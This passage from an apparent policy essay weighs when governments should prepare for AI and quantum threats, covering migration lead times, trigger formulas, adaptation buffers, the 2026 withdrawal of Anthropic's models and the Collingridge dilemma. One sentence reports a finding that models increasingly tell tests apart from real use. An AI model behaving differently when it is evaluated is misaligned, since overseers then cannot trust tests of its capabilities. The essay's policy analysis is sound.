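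The unpublished discoveries reduce z for some systems, by an amount that outsiders cannot estimate. The lattice results mean that an institution could also prepare on time but choose the wrong protection. The Cryptography Incident Review Group therefore recommends systems in which engineers can quickly replace one encryption scheme with another. In the earlier example, data had to stay secret for ten years and migration took four, so a threat twelve years away exposed the data. If engineers could migrate in one year, the total would be eleven years and the data would be safe.

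The group also encourages hybrids, which combine schemes based on different mathematics so that an attacker has to break both. If each scheme had a 5% chance of failing within ten years and the failures were independent, the chance of both failing would be 0.25%. But the failures may not be independent, since AI systems are now searching both kinds of mathematics for weaknesses.

Some preparation is cheapest at the time of purchase. From 1 January 2027, new equipment for American national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms. *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports the NSA's warning that some equipment bought today might be impossible to secure later. The buyer of a device that will be used for 15 years and cannot be updated has to decide now whether it needs quantum-resistant encryption.

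### Fixed dates

A fixed date gives suppliers time to build products and lets finance departments budget for them. It suits migrations like this one, in which thousands of organisations have to change compatible systems and none gains much by moving alone. But a government sets the date from a forecast and may not revise it when the forecast changes; the American target of 2035 stood for four years.

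A single law can also set some dates too early and others too late. The EU postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems because the technical standards were not ready. But its powers to enforce the rules for general-purpose models did not begin until August 2026, as Just Security pointed out, and Anthropic had already announced Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities, by mid-April. A law could reduce this problem by requiring a yearly review of its dates and stating in advance what evidence would change them.

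### Triggers

Governments can use a measurement instead of a date to trigger a policy. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends different evidence for different policies. Governments should base security measures on a model's demonstrated capabilities, because a model that could help design a pathogen is dangerous before anyone sells it. They can base help for workers on observed job losses and wages. They should continue supporting research whatever the forecast, since stopping and restarting it is expensive.

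A trigger works only if the time between the measurement and the event is at least as long as the lead time. For a technology that follows a logistic curve, the right trigger is

a* / (K − a*) = exp(−r·m) × a / (K − a)

Here a is the level of use at which the institution has to be ready, a* is the level at which it must start preparing, m is the lead time, K is the ceiling and r is the speed. Suppose a ministry wants a three-year programme to be working when half of American firms use AI. With a ceiling of 80% and the Census Bureau's measured speed of 0.54 a year, it should start when 20% of firms use AI. American firms passed that level in spring 2026. If the ministry waited for 40%, it would be about two years late.

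The ceiling is a guess, as in any such forecast. Refitting the curve with a ceiling of 100% puts the trigger at 18%, and a ceiling of 60% puts it at 27%. If being late is worse than being early, the ministry should use the lower figure. It should also allow for the time statisticians need to collect and publish the data.

Triggers based on capability may also fail because a test misses a dangerous ability. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. Even when a measurement is clear, governments may not act on it. AI systems have passed professional exams and mastered benchmarks that researchers had designed to last for years, yet no single result changed policy dramatically. RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* concludes that thresholds should prompt a reassessment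 rather than an automatic response, because nobody can fully anticipate the circumstances that determine the right response.

That is sensible for a measure such as licensing, but it could allow the delay that triggers are meant to prevent. A compromise is to make the meeting automatic and leave its outcome open. For instance, a law could require a minister to publish a decision within 60 days after a threshold is passed.

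### Adaptation buffers

Leading companies usually develop a dangerous capability before most people can obtain it. The policy researcher Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls this interval an "adaptation buffer". It begins when experts can clearly foresee what a capability will allow, and ends when bad actors have access to it. Governments can use the time to secure hospitals, screen orders for synthetic DNA or stockpile protective equipment. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* describes the general aim as reducing the expected harm from a capability at a given level of diffusion.

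Toner gives two ways to lengthen the buffer. Companies can delay wide release, which moves its end later, and researchers can get better at forecasting particular capabilities, which moves its beginning earlier. Suppose experts foresee an ability a year before the first model has it, and open-weight models match that model three months later, about the average lag Epoch AI estimated. If securing hospital networks takes three years, the 15-month buffer will end 21 months before the work is done. Waiting for a demonstration before starting would add another year to the delay.

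Toner thinks delays of this kind are worthwhile but opposes trying to withhold a capability permanently, because as training gets cheaper, a government would have to watch more people and smaller computers every year. Toner also concedes that buffers might fail if a new technique suddenly made models that people have already downloaded much better at hacking, or if several threats arrived within a few years of each other. The argument is about people misusing AI and does not cover the risk of people losing control of it.

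Anthropic created such a buffer in April 2026, when it withheld Mythos from general release because of the model's hacking abilities, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *No to Laissez-Faire on AI, Yes to a Light Touch* (2026). The encryption discoveries created another. Two companies found weaknesses separately within a few months, which suggests that a third developer could too. That may be why both companies chose 2027 for their own systems, although their statement includes no expected date for anyone else's discovery.

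### Standing capacity and the withdrawals of June 2026

Governments can also fund capacity that would be useful under many forecasts, such as staff who can test models, agreements with companies about access, and systems for reporting incidents. *Radical Optionality* argues for this because transformative AI could plausibly arrive within ten years and nobody knows what abilities it will have. With this capacity in place, governments can respond faster, which makes it safer to wait before taking further action. However, it costs money every year, and a government may cut it after a few quiet years. Expert staff are also of little use if they have no legal power to act or if ministers ignore them.

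On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department improvised, using export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The models returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). That analysis argues that the government now has a licensing system in practice, although a June executive order had called for a voluntary framework and disclaimed any licensing requirement.

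A separate Lawfare article describes the shutdown as a response to a vulnerability that Anthropic said was common in many openly available models. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, but if it was right, the shutdown took a tool away from legitimate users while attackers could exploit the same weakness in other models. Export controls were an odd choice in any case, because they exist to keep goods and knowledge from foreigners, and criminals in the United States can misuse a model too.

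The improvised order had some advantages. The government acted quickly with a power it already had, and the restriction lasted only 19 days. If the models had been about to cause serious harm, a slower and better-designed procedure might have been useless. But neither the companies nor the hospitals and banks that might have been relying on the models could know beforehand what would lead to a withdrawal or what would end it. Published criteria and a quick right of appeal would have kept most of the speed.

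A month earlier, in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan had written that an extraordinary intervention restricts an activity because of anticipated harm, puts the burden on people who are not directly responsible for the harm, and bypasses the normal process of government. The withdrawal arguably did all three. Kapoor and Narayanan expected governments that neglected ordinary preparation to end up taking such measures, because an executive order needs far fewer people to agree than a programme to secure thousands of hospitals.

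### Acting before the evidence is in

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described why such decisions tend to come at a bad time, a problem now called the Collingridge dilemma. When a technology is new, governments can change its course easily but do not know what harm it will do. By the time they know, people and businesses depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. Open-weight models are an extreme example, because a developer can alter a model before release but cannot recall it afterwards.

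Bengio and colleagues describe a related "evidence dilemma". AI's abilities improve quickly, while evidence about its risks appears slowly. A government that acts too early may entrench measures that do not work, and one that waits for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. Collingridge worried mainly that the technology would become hard to change, but bad rules can also become hard to change.

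Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a law that classifies all AI in insurance or hiring as high-risk, although the tasks within each field range from deciding a claim to reading text off a scanned form. Businesses then organise themselves around the law's categories, even for uses that did not exist when it was written. But early rules can also help a technology spread. After the Federal Aviation Administration set clear rules for small drones in 2016, the numbers of registered drones and certified pilots rose rapidly. In such cases, acting early may do no harm and could even be beneficial, which would make E negative.

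Collingridge's answer was to prefer decisions that people can easily correct. The readiness rule supports this because an easily reversed measure has a low E, which justifies an earlier date.

### The case for waiting and the case for acting early

Narayanan and Kapoor object to using probabilities for AI policy at all. Insurers can estimate the chance of a car crash from millions of past crashes, but no comparable record exists for AI catastrophes, and experts' estimates differ by orders of magnitude. They also argue that a state should not restrict people's freedom based on beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and that nobody knows how to quantify the harm of violating that principle.

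This is a serious objection to putting a single probability into the rule, but planners can also use the rule to calculate the threshold first and then check which estimates exceed it. Suppose estimates of the chance of some event within the lead time range from 2% to 40%. If being a year late is 99 times as bad as being a year early, the threshold is 1%, and everyone should agree to start. If the two are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, and everyone should agree to wait. The disagreement about probability matters only for measures with thresholds between 2% and 40%. This method is less useful if people also disagree about how bad each error is, as they often will.

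Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to postpone restrictions on AI, but not preparation. They recommend building resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. Their "no regret" measures include early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers, more technical experts in government and help for defenders who want to use AI. They argue that if restricting access gains only a few months, governments should urgently invest in protections that will still work afterwards.

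Past experience partly supports Kapoor and Narayanan. The American government once restricted exports of encryption software and investigated a programmer for releasing some, because officials feared that criminals would use it. Courts and later administrations reversed most of those restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. Had the restrictions lasted, encryption would be much less common today and computer systems much less secure. Tools that automatically find software flaws have also been freely available for years, and defenders have used them well. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the transition was painful, with 15-year-olds bringing down major websites, and that earlier government action could plausibly have reduced the damage.

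The argument for acting early is strongest where preparation takes longer than the harm takes to arrive. The RAND researchers note that better unemployment insurance and retraining need years of legislation and administration, so a government that waits for mass job losses won't have them ready during the worst period. Expertise in testing AI will be useful even if the most powerful systems are decades away.

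They warn against pushing this too far. If a possible catastrophe is bad enough, L can justify any amount of spending and any restriction. Excessive caution also does harm, but the harm is hard to see because nobody can count the inventions people never pursued or the small firms that could not afford to comply. A government should therefore have to estimate E as carefully as L, and include in E the defensive uses of AI that a restriction would prevent.

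| Decision | What matters most | Reasonable approach |
|---|---|---|
| New encryption for long-lived secrets | Nobody can protect data after a spy has copied it | Start now, with a fixed date and replaceable schemes |
| Securing hospitals against AI-assisted hacking | The buffer is probably shorter than the work | Start when experts foresee the capability |
| Help for displaced workers | Slow to build, but quick to expand once it exists | Build the system now and expand it when job losses appear |
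| AI rules in a school | Cheap to change, and use spreads quickly | Act early, with an expiry date and a survey of pupils |
| Letting AI diagnose patients without a doctor | Tests can miss errors that appear in practice | Wait for results from supervised use |
| Licensing the most capable models | Costly if wrong, with disputed probabilities | Prepare the tests and legal criteria now, and require evidence before using them |

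Licensing is the hardest of these decisions because a mistake in either direction could do serious harm. A government can prepare tests and criteria without committing to use them, which would spare it from having to invent them in a hurry. But a licensing office that already exists may look for things to regulate, and companies may start treating its draft criteria as law. A legislature that wants to be ready to license models without restricting them yet should therefore require a separate vote before the office can block a model, with a short emergency power that lapses unless legislators renew it.
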